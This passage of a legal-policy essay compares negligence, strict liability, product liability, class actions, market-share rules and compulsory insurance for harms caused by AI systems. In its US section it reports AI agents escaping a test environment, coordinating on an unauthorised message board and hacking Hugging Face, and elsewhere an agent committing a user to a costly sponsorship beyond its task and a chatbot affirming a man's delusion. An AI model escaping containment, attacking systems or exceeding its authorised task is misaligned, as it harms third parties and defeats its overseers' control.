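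A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, avoids this problem by basing liability on the outcome instead of the capability. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for all catastrophic harm that their models cause, and victims wouldn't have to prove a defect. But strict liability would then apply only to the harms that developers are least able to pay for.

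### Proving carelessness from outside the company

A victim can often see what a model did but not what its developer did beforehand, because the test results and internal warnings belong to the company. Expert witnesses may also be hard to find, because many of the people who best understand frontier models used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, or need their permission to study the models.

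Suppose a chatbot agrees with a delusional man that his brother is plotting to kill him, and the man attacks his brother, who suffers $1 million of harm. Proving that the developer was careless would cost the brother $400,000 and has a 60% chance of success, so his claim is worth $200,000. Under strict liability, he has to prove only that the chatbot caused the attack. If that costs $100,000 and has an 80% chance of success, his claim is worth $700,000. Under negligence, the developer will therefore offer him much less to settle, even if it was careless.

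Ramakrishnan wants to close most of this gap within negligence law by creating what he calls a malfunction doctrine. It would work as follows:

1. The victim proves what the model did and that it caused the injury.
2. The judge decides whether this counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests asking whether the act would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person had done it, or whether it violated a clear expectation of safety.
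3. If it does count, the case goes to a jury, which may conclude from the model's behaviour alone that the developer was careless.
4. The developer can present evidence of its precautions, and it wins if the jury decides that it took reasonable care.

In a stronger version, the jury must find for the victim unless the developer proves that it was careful. Both versions extend an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. The court let him win without having to show what the warehouse's staff had done wrong, because barrels don't usually fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless.

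If the doctrine cut the brother's costs to $150,000 and raised his chance of winning to 70%, his claim would be worth $550,000. But the doctrine wouldn't help a patient who received a plausible diagnosis that turned out to be wrong, since even a careful developer's chatbot will sometimes make such mistakes. Developers could therefore offer medical advice without paying for every error. The doctrine also doesn't reduce the activity-level problem, because a developer that convinces the jury it was careful still pays nothing.

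Weil raises another problem of proof under negligence, which strict liability avoids. Besides showing that the developer was careless and that the model caused the injury, the victim must show that the carelessness caused it. If a developer skipped a month of testing, the victim has to show that another month would have revealed the fault, which may be impossible for a system that nobody fully understands.

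Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Guido Calabresi, by then a judge, considered the death of a woman whose doctors had prescribed too large a dose of a drug. His opinion allows a court to infer causation when an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens. Not every judge goes this far, so a victim can't rely on this inference in advance.

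Easier proof also doesn't help if the developer had no legal duty to prevent the loss. US negligence law covers injuries and property damage, but purely financial losses and emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan therefore suggests that courts borrow from criminal law and require developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be fraud or hacking if a person did them.

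### Product liability

Product liability is a separate body of law that makes sellers pay for injuries caused by defects in their products. Only parts of it are strict, although lawyers often call all of it that. If a bottle explodes because the glass is cracked, the manufacturer is liable however careful it was. If the design is at fault, many courts compare its risks with its benefits, a test close to the Hand formula. California makes this test easier for victims. Once they show that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under a stricter test, a product is defective if it is less safe than consumers expect.

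US courts have not settled whether AI systems count as products, although a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as one in 2025. Even if they do, product liability applies only to things that a company sells or distributes commercially. Negligence can apply where product liability would not, such as when a thief steals a poorly guarded model, a developer publishes a model's weights without a commercial motive, or an agent does harm while its developer is using it internally.

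Ramakrishnan also worries that product liability would direct jurors to the wrong questions. In design cases, California courts tell jurors to consider whether a safer alternative design was feasible. That question makes sense if a developer instructed its chatbot to please users whatever they said, but little sense if the developer had too few staff watching for misuse, since no change to the model would have fixed that. Jurors can consider negligence in the same trial, but they may carry the confusion over to that claim.

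A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would reduce the uncertainty by naming the frontier developer as the manufacturer of its model and giving courts a list of factors for deciding whether a model is defective. Ramakrishnan is open to adding product liability to negligence, but he doesn't think it can replace negligence because product liability has gaps in what it covers.

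### What lawsuits reveal and what they cost

Proving negligence requires a victim to find out how the company made its decisions, whereas strict liability does not. The investigation can embarrass the company and alert regulators. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that private lawyers' investigations have helped bring about car recalls, and other studies in which damage to a company's reputation deterred it more than the money it lost in court.

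Under strict liability, plaintiffs would still have some reason to investigate, because evidence of bad conduct can bring punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Ramakrishnan also questions whether it is fair to make an injured person pay for an investigation mainly so that the public can learn from it. That objection seems decisive where a legislature can get the information in another way, as California does by requiring developers to report serious incidents. But a lawsuit can reveal why managers ignored a warning, which a report to the state may not explain.

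Strict liability makes each case cheaper, since nobody has to argue about reasonable care, but it gives more people a claim. Suppose a product injures 100 people a year, and 30 of them can plausibly allege carelessness. If a negligence case costs the two sides $500,000 together, 30 cases cost $15 million. If a strict liability case costs $100,000 and all 100 victims sue, the total is $10 million. At $200,000 per case, the total is $20 million, and strict liability is the more expensive system. Disputes over whether an AI system caused the harm, which can arise under both rules, could easily raise the cost of a strict liability case to $200,000.

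### The law in Europe and the United States

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. A 2025 California law prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, but victims must still prove carelessness unless they can use another rule, such as product liability. The table shows how the main new laws and proposals, as of early December 2026, would change this.

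| Measure | Liability rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU revised Product Liability Directive | Strict liability for defective products | Due in national law by 9 December 2026 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Negligence, with easier proof | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Negligence and strict liability | US Senate bill from 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Close to negligence for developers | US Senate bill from October 2026 |
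| CLAIM Act | Easier lawsuits over harm by AI agents; exact rule still open | US House discussion draft from October 2026 |

The EU's revised directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. Courts must presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, but the presumption concerns the product, not the developer's conduct. Courts must also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to hand over relevant evidence after a court orders it to.

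The directive is not fully strict, because a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. Where it applies, it could excuse developers for the unpredictable behaviour that is Weil's main reason for wanting strict liability. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company whose servers an AI agent has damaged cannot.

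The AI Liability Directive would have filled part of that gap by making ordinary negligence claims easier to bring, for companies as well as individuals. Victims could have asked courts to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it, because it saw no prospect of agreement. A call to revive it followed in October 2026. A new proposal would have to go through the EU's legislative process from the beginning.

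In the United States, attacks by AI agents on other organisations' computers prompted the latest proposals. The most widely discussed attack was on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. An investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them carried out the attack.

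On 30 September 2026, a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired it, called for new AI regulation, which much of his party and the White House opposed. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Hawley wanted AI developers to face product-liability standards.

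The bill that Hawley announced the next day with Chris Murphy, a Democrat, is closer to a negligence rule. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, explains that it would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

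Under these terms, a case about Hugging Face would probably depend on whether OpenAI's test environment was a reasonable safeguard. Hugging Face could point to the 70,000 messages and ask why nobody had stopped the agents sooner. Under strict liability, it would only need to prove that OpenAI's agents caused the damage. Product liability would be a poor fit because OpenAI was testing the agents and had not sold them. The bill would also base a developer's duty of care on the criminal law, as Ramakrishnan wants courts to do. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, said that existing law is poorly suited to hacking that no human intended.

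*AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Hawley–Murphy bill has been introduced. The CLAIM Act is still a discussion draft, which Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. She can still change it before introducing it. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by their agents. A law could do this either by removing the need to prove carelessness or by making carelessness easier to prove.

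The AI LEAD Act, an older Senate bill, combines the two rules. According to Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog on product liability litigation, the Act would let people sue on four grounds: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

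## Dealing with harms that have many victims or many causes

Negligence and strict liability both rely on a victim who finds it worthwhile to sue and can show who caused the harm. If a technology harms millions of people slightly, none of them will find it worthwhile to sue. If many firms make similar products, or several firms contribute to one product, the victim may not know whom to sue.

### Small losses to millions of people

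Suppose an AI shopping assistant has five million users, and a fault makes it choose slightly more expensive products than they asked for. Each user loses $8, and together they lose $40 million. The company could repair the fault for $5 million. But even a small claim takes a user perhaps $50 and a morning, so nobody sues and the company doesn't repair the fault.

In a class action, a few victims sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and their lawyers usually take a share of the winnings. If the case costs the lawyers $4 million and has a 50% chance of earning them a quarter of the $40 million, their expected fee is $5 million, so they will take the case. The company now expects to pay $20 million, so it repairs the fault. If each user had lost only $5, the expected fee would be about $3.1 million and no lawyer would take the case, although the repair would still be well worth its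 cost.

Class actions compensate people badly. The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that in the median consumer settlement it studied, 9% of the people notified made a claim. At that rate the assistant's users would collect $3.6 million of the $40 million. If the settlement lets the company keep the rest, leaving the fault alone may still have been cheaper than fixing it. If the rest goes to a charity, the users get no more money, but the company loses the full $40 million and has a good reason to avoid the next fault.

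Companies can also use contracts to block class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. The US Supreme Court let AT&T enforce contract terms that made each customer go to arbitration alone. Such terms would protect the assistant's developer from class actions by its users, but they don't protect a factory from people who breathe its smoke and have no contract with it. For a class action to proceed, a judge must also find that the victims' claims have enough in common, which is easier for one pricing fault than for a million different conversations with a chatbot.

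A public authority can sue without gathering the victims, and arbitration terms that customers accepted don't normally bind it. But it may have few staff and other priorities. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), companies that use software to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home must tell the people affected and explain refusals. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, quotes the attorney general's plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Until 2030, if a violation can be corrected, the attorney general must also give the company 60 days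 to do so before suing. A company therefore loses little by waiting for the notice before it complies, unless the state can show that it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

A fine restores the incentive if it reflects the total harm. If the regulator has a 50% chance of noticing the assistant's fault, the earlier formula gives a fine of $80 million. The users get nothing back, but the regulator needs only an estimate of their average loss, not their names. When each customer loses little, laws that set a fixed penalty per affected customer can make the total penalty far larger than the harm. At $500 a customer, the company would owe $2.5 billion for $40 million of harm, and the threat of such a penalty could keep useful products off the market.

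### When nobody can tell who did it

Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In a US civil case, the victim has to show that it probably would not have.

The "but for" test produces an absurd result when either of two causes would have been enough to cause the harm. If two careless campers start separate fires that merge and burn down a house, each can say that the other's fire would have destroyed it anyway. Courts usually make an exception and hold both liable.

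The "more likely than not" test also fails when one of several careless people caused the harm and nobody knows which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man, and a shot hit him in the eye. Each hunter was 50% likely to have fired that shot, which is not enough to meet the test. California's highest court required each hunter to prove he had not fired the shot. Neither could, so both were liable for the whole loss.

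### Paying by share of sales

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered a case with many more companies that might have caused the harm. Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a bladder tumour because her mother took DES, a synthetic hormone sold to prevent miscarriages, while pregnant. The cancers linked to DES took at least 10 or 12 years to appear, and by then few daughters could find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. About 200 companies had made the drug, and only five were before the court.

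The court refused to treat the five like the two hunters, because the company responsible might not be among them. It created a new rule instead:

1. The victim sues companies that together sold a "substantial" share of the DES her mother might have taken.
2. Each company can escape by proving that it couldn't have made the pills. One had already done so, by showing that it started making DES after Sindell was born.
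3. Each remaining company pays a part of the damages equal to its share of the market.

If 1,000 women each suffered $1 million of harm, a company with 40% of pill sales would pay $400,000 in each case, or $400 million in total. Its pills probably injured about 400 of the women, so its total payment roughly matches the harm it did, even though it pays the wrong amount in each case.

Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company might pay although it very probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury, and that nobody could tell what a "substantial" share was. The Supreme Court of California held in *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985) that 10% was not enough. Three years later it ruled that each company owes only its own share, so a woman who sues the makers of 70% of the drug recovers at most 70% of her loss. Richardson's first objection has force if the aim is justice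 between two particular parties. But deterrence depends on the total each company pays, which would have been close to zero under the ordinary rule.

Market share works as a measure of harm for DES because every company made the drug to the same formula, but AI models differ in how dangerous they are. If a company with 40% of sales made its product safer and injured 300 people instead of 400, total injuries would fall from 1,000 to 900. At $1 million per injury, the company would pay 40% of $900 million, or $360 million, instead of $400 million. It would save $40 million by preventing $100 million of harm, and its rivals would save the other $60 million.

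### Paying by probability

Sometimes it is clear who might have caused a harm but not whether they did. For example, a town might have 100 cases of lung cancer a year from other causes, each doing $1 million of harm, and a factory whose fumes cause some more. Doctors can't tell which patients the factory made ill.

| | Fumes add 40 cancers | Fumes add 150 cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the factory caused a given cancer | 29% | 60% |
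| Harm the factory does | $40 million | $150 million |
| It pays if victims must show "more likely than not" | $0 | $250 million |
| It pays in proportion to the probability | $40 million | $150 million |

Under the usual standard, the factory pays for either all of the patients' losses or none of them. Shavell showed in 1985 that this can deter too little or too much, and that damages proportional to the probability that the factory caused the harm correct both errors. But each of the 140 patients in the first column then gets about $286,000, including the 100 whom the factory never harmed, and the 40 it did harm get less than a third of their loss.

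Britain's highest court ruled in *Barker v Corus* (2006) that when a worker developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, each responsible employer should pay according to how much it had added to the worker's risk. Many of the other employers had gone out of business, so victims were not fully compensated, and Parliament reversed the rule for mesothelioma within months.

Proportional liability also needs a reliable background rate of the harm. Epidemiologists can supply one for lung cancer, but nobody knows how many of the suicidal people who talk to a chatbot would have died even if they had never used one. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) looks at pooled compensation funds, like those for vaccine injuries, as another way to pay victims when fault is hard to assign. A fund can pay without anyone having to establish which company was responsible, but if every company pays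 the same levy, the levy gives none of them a reason to be careful.

### Dividing fault along the AI supply chain

Several parties may contribute to a harm caused by an AI system. One company trains the model, another builds an application on it, a third deploys the application to the public, and a user gives it instructions. Tran describes a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on a model whose weights a US company has published. If the chatbot gives false advice, a patient has a fairly clear claim against the local firm, but it is unsettled whether the US company is liable.

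Suppose a patient loses $100,000, and a court assigns 30% of the fault to the model's developer, 20% to the application builder, 40% to the clinic that deployed it and 10% to the patient. The patient can recover at most $90,000. If the builder is bankrupt and each party owes only its own share, the patient gets $70,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $90,000 from either the developer or the clinic, which then covers the builder's share.

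Fixed shares can weaken deterrence. If the developer always pays 30% of the harm, it won't spend $4 million on a safeguard that prevents $10 million of harm, because it saves only $3 million. A negligence rule can avoid this, because a developer that skips the safeguard when everyone else has been careful is solely at fault and pays the full $10 million. The incentive weakens again if the others are careless too, because they share the liability.

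With AI agents, a court must also decide whether the user or the system chose the harmful step. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells the case of a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao would ask at what point the agent went beyond the task the user had authorised. Seeking meetings was within that task, but agreeing to the sponsorship arguably was not, which points towards the developer being responsible. The main evidence would be the log of the user's instructions and the agent's actions.

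### Why published weights are harder to trace

A developer that publishes a model's weights has no logs of how people use it, so Ramakrishnan worries that the ordinary causation rule favours the riskier form of release. The only log may belong to the attacker, who can delete it. Retraining may also change the model's behaviour so much that samples of its output no longer reveal the model's origin.

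Suppose misuse of a model would do $50 million of harm if people could use it only through the developer's servers, and victims could use the server logs to trace 60% of that harm. The developer would then expect to pay $30 million. If the developer published the weights instead, it couldn't cut off abusers, so misuse would do $80 million of harm, but victims could trace only 5% of it and the developer would expect to pay $4 million. Publishing the weights would therefore save the developer $26 million, even though it would do $30 million more harm.

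Courts could make developers pay in proportion to the chance that their model was involved. The number of downloads would be a poor measure of that chance, since one downloader may attack a million people while thousands of others do no harm. A legislature could instead require courts to presume that an untraceable attack came from a model with published weights. Developers would then no longer benefit when attacks can't be traced to their models, but those who publish weights would have to pay for attacks made with other models. The rule would also discourage releases that mostly help defenders.

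### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

Colorado's act, which replaced a broader AI law that never took effect, also specifies who pays when automated decisions discriminate. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI might delay the act, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC* (2026), still expected the act to take effect on 1 January 2027.

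In lawsuits under the state's existing discrimination laws, courts must divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. If an older applicant wins $200,000 because a hiring tool unlawfully rejected him, a developer that was 60% at fault owes $120,000 and the employer owes $80,000. The developer owes nothing if the employer used the tool in a way the developer had not intended, marketed or agreed to. The act creates no new right to sue and no new joint and several liability. It also cancels contract terms that make one company cover the other's liability for discrimination, so a powerful developer can't use a contract to push that cost onto its customers.

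The rule covers only part of the supply chain. A company that makes a component doesn't count as a developer if someone builds the component into a decision tool without the company's actual knowledge. A frontier developer whose general-purpose model ends up in a hiring tool may therefore owe nothing under the act. It also has a reason not to ask what its customers are building, much as the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating their own systems.

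### How mock jurors divide the blame

Any rule that divides fault depends on the people who apply it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans recruited online to each judge two of four invented accidents involving generative AI, including a scam that used a cloned voice and an agent that deleted business data.

The participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer, a role that included the developer. They then learned that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and divided the fault again without it. Finally, they learned how the law uses fault to set payments, and divided the fault a third time while a calculator showed how much each party would pay.

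In the first round, 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. When they had to reassign that blame, they gave some of it to the victim, the user or both, rather than all of it to the deployer, in 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, then changed this to 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user. On a $100,000 loss, that change would reduce the victim's maximum compensation from $90,000 to $75,000.

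The 73% figure overstates the problem because it includes people who only scaled up everyone's share to fill the gap. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues found a shift towards victims or users in 27% of the answers.

The last round tested whether jurors adjust their findings to get round a legal threshold. Two-thirds of the participants learned one of the four rules in the table, and the rest learned rules without thresholds.

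| Rule | Threshold | Rise in findings on the victim's side of it, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | A victim with any fault gets nothing | 2.2 (−2.3 to 6.6) |
| 50% bar | A victim with 50% or more gets nothing | 4.7 (−3.0 to 12.5) |
| Joint and several liability | A deployer with any fault can owe all the damages | 0.6 (−6.4 to 7.5) |
| Joint and several liability from 51% | A deployer with 51% or more can owe all the damages | 6.8 (−1.3 to 14.9) |

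No single effect was statistically significant, though the four together gave a small rise of 3.9 points. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold. The people whose answers crossed usually gave new reasons about the facts and didn't mention the money. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming the deployer had promised to keep data safe, a promise that wasn't in the story.

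Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI, partly because jurors seem unlikely to invent fault to trigger it. The evidence for that is weak because the intervals are wide, few initial answers were near some of the thresholds, and participants decided alone rather than deliberating as a jury. Colorado law also reduces the temptation to invent fault, since Section 13-21-111.5 of the Colorado Revised Statutes forbids telling jurors the effect of their division of fault among defendants. The finding about misplaced blame is stronger, but joint liability only partly solves that problem. It helps when jurors shift blame to a user who can't pay, but not when they shift it to the victim.

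### Harms that no lawsuit reaches

Some harms have no victim whose loss a court could measure. If fake recordings change the result of an election, no voter can show a personal loss in dollars. Other harms have no single cause, as when fakes become so common that people stop believing genuine recordings. Weil concludes that these problems need other policies, but doesn't say which.

Rules about conduct can cover part of the gap, because an official needs to prove only that someone broke them. In January 2024, a political consultant sent thousands of New Hampshire voters a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for faking the caller's number, without having to work out how many people stayed home because of the call. Rules about content are harder to defend in the United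 States. In 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws on deceptive AI-made election material, one of them on free-speech grounds. Requiring developers to mark AI-made recordings might protect public trust more broadly, although people who run a model from its published weights can often remove the marks.

Liability does not remove the competitive pressure to skip tests. Suppose two developers would each like to spend three months on extra tests, but whichever tests alone loses $300 million of business to the other. Both may skip the tests, even though both would prefer that both ran them. If one of the systems then hurts somebody, the victim can sue its developer, but not the rival whose hurry made testing so expensive. A testing rule that binds both developers removes the disadvantage. A private agreement to slow down might do the same, but it could break competition law unless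 the government approved it. Neither would bind a developer in another country, so governments would need a treaty to relieve the pressure from abroad.

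## Covering harms larger than a firm can pay for

Victims who know which company harmed them and win in court can still collect only what the company has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this limit affects a company's behaviour before an accident. A business with $30,000 that might do $100,000 of damage will treat the accident as a loss of $30,000, because it cannot be made to pay the other $70,000.

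Such a firm takes too little care, and it takes on work it would turn down if it had to pay for all the harm. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million of assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, because the company can't lose more than its $100 million.

### Three safety regimes

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence handles this problem better than strict liability does. He gives the example of an AI developer with $5 billion in assets whose system might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 2% without safeguards, and the developer can lower it with a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety regime. The last two columns of the table are for strict liability, under which the developer pays for its safeguards and loses all its assets if the catastrophe happens.

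| Regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected harm | Developer with $5 billion expects to pay | Developer with $100 billion expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $2 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $1.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $550 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $300 million |

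Society should choose the comprehensive regime, which has the lowest total cost, but under strict liability the developer with $5 billion chooses the basic regime. Switching to the advanced regime would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, but it would cost the developer another $40 million and lower its own expected loss by only $25 million.

Under negligence, the result depends on which regime the court treats as reasonable care.

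| Liability rule | Developer with $5 billion chooses | Developer with $100 billion chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Basic | Comprehensive |
| Negligence, court requires basic | Basic | Basic |
| Negligence, court requires advanced | Advanced | Advanced |
| Negligence, court requires comprehensive | Basic | Comprehensive |

If the court requires the advanced regime, the developer with $5 billion can comply for $50 million and owe nothing more. Staying with the basic regime would cost it $60 million on average, so it complies. Here Ramakrishnan is right that a negligence rule does better. But the standard under the Hand formula is the comprehensive regime, which costs $200 million. The developer would spend less by keeping the basic regime, which is negligent but has an expected cost of $60 million.

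Negligence gives this developer far too little incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, although Ramakrishnan writes that it gives the developer a "significant rational incentive" to adopt both that regime and the advanced one. Even with no safeguards, the developer expects to lose only 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million. No rule that puts only its assets at risk can make it spend $200 million to avoid that loss.

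He adds that the incentive depends on how closely the developer expects the court's view of reasonable care to follow reductions in risk. If the developer is sure that a jury would call the basic regime careless, the advanced regime is worth buying only if the chance that a jury would call that careless too is below 40%.

These results fit Shavell's general finding that negligence starts to work at a lower level of assets than strict liability, but that a firm with little enough to lose ignores both. In the example, a developer obeys a comprehensive standard under negligence once it has $30 billion in assets, and chooses the same regime under strict liability once it has $37.5 billion, so negligence has the advantage only between those two figures.

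*On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) finds the opposite ranking for precautions that cost money, with more care under strict liability. A firm can't lose money in court that it has already spent on safeguards, which makes safeguards slightly cheaper for a firm that may go bankrupt anyway. The effect is tiny here, worth $250,000 for the advanced regime, because a catastrophe is so unlikely.

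### Developers with more to lose

Under strict liability, a developer with $100 billion chooses the comprehensive regime without a court having to work out which regime is best. Under negligence, it does only what the court requires, so if the court requires only the basic regime, the developer spends $10 million and leaves society with $2 billion of expected harm. Ramakrishnan's argument from insolvency therefore gives no reason to prefer negligence for rich developers. A developer's stock market value is a poor guide to whether it could pay for the harm, since that value would probably collapse after a catastrophe, just when victims wanted to collect.

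Some harms are too large for even the richest companies to pay for. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with a little under $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The other is more profitable and has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, the safer release may help it persuade a jury that it was careful. If its assets are $900 billion and the safer release improves its chance of escaping liability by ten percentage points, its expected liability falls by $900 million. This is a real incentive, but it is small compared with the $40 billion of expected harm that the safer release prevents.

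Ramakrishnan also thinks a negligence rule changes arguments inside the company, because its lawyers can tell managers that following the best testing practices may save the firm from ruin. They can't say this under strict liability.

### Gambling before ruin

A firm close to ruin may seek out more risk as well as neglect safety. Suppose a developer has $1 billion and owes $1.2 billion to people it has harmed. If it stops now, its owners get nothing. If it releases an untested system, it has a 20% chance of earning $2 billion and an 80% chance of earning nothing and doing $3 billion of harm. Society loses $2 billion on average from the release. But the owners have a 20% chance of keeping $1.8 billion after the firm pays what it owes, which is worth $360 million to them on average, so they release it.

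The earlier victims bear part of the cost of this gamble. They would collect $1 billion if the developer stopped. If it gambles and loses, they must share that $1 billion with the new victims, so they can expect only about $470 million.

Banks have the same incentive. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that a bank has a reason to make risky loans if the government insures its depositors at a price that doesn't reflect the risk. In the 1980s many insolvent American savings banks stayed open and made riskier loans, and cleaning up the industry cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Not every failing firm behaves this way, since managers have careers to protect and lenders may take control first. But an AI developer that is running out of money while its rivals pull ahead could be tempted to take similar risks even if it owes no damages.

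### Minimum assets

One remedy is to let a firm do dangerous work only if it has a minimum amount of assets that could be used to pay damages. In the three-regime example, requiring $37.5 billion would be enough to make a firm under strict liability choose the comprehensive regime, even though the harm would be $200 billion. Shavell shows that in his model the best requirement is always lower than the full harm. A firm with slightly less than the full amount takes almost as much care as one that has it, so excluding that firm would lose the benefits of its work for little gain in safety.

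The requirement is crude because it excludes small firms however careful they are. Shavell's 1986 article describes a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but does only about $100,000 on average. A rule that its owner must have $2 million would exclude people who would gladly pay the $100,000. A threshold of $37.5 billion would exclude almost every AI startup and university. Regulators would also have to keep checking, since a company can meet the requirement when it applies for a licence and then pay the money out to shareholders.

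### Compulsory insurance

A small firm can pay for a large harm if it has insurance, but judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy any. If the business with $30,000 in the first example bought full cover, seven-tenths of its premium would pay for losses that its victims would otherwise bear. The law therefore has to require the insurance, as most US states do for drivers.

Suppose the developer with $5 billion had to insure the whole $200 billion. If the insurer can see which safeguards the developer uses, a fair premium is $4 billion with no safeguards, $2 billion with the basic regime, $1 billion with the advanced one and $200 million with the comprehensive one. The developer then chooses the comprehensive regime, because it is the cheapest at $400 million for the premium and safeguards together.

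If the insurer can't see the safeguards, it has to charge the same premium whatever the developer does. The developer then has no financial reason to buy any safeguards, which is worse than the basic regime it would have chosen without insurance. The insurer will expect this and charge $4 billion, so at least the developer will release the system only if the release is worth more than that. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance can be worse than a minimum-asset rule when insurers can't observe care.

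Mandatory insurance can cover less than the whole harm and still lead the developer to choose the comprehensive regime. Because it has $5 billion of its own at stake, about $32.5 billion of cover would be enough if the insurer could see the developer's safeguards.

### How nuclear power shares the cost

The United States covers nuclear accidents through compulsory insurance and an industry pool. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private companies to build reactors. The act limited what they would owe after an accident and guaranteed the public a source of compensation. The table lists the current layers of coverage, taken from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, published in July 2025.

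| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site that had the accident | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Anything above that | Congress decides whether to pay | No fixed sum |

After a $10 billion accident, insurers would pay $500 million and the owners would pay $100 million for each reactor. After a $200 billion accident, the fund would run out at about $16 billion, or 8% of the harm. For comparison, Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensation for the Fukushima accident would cost about ¥8 trillion, or roughly $70 billion at the time.

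The scheme has worked well for small accidents. After the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, insurance adjusters soon advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million of private cover then available.

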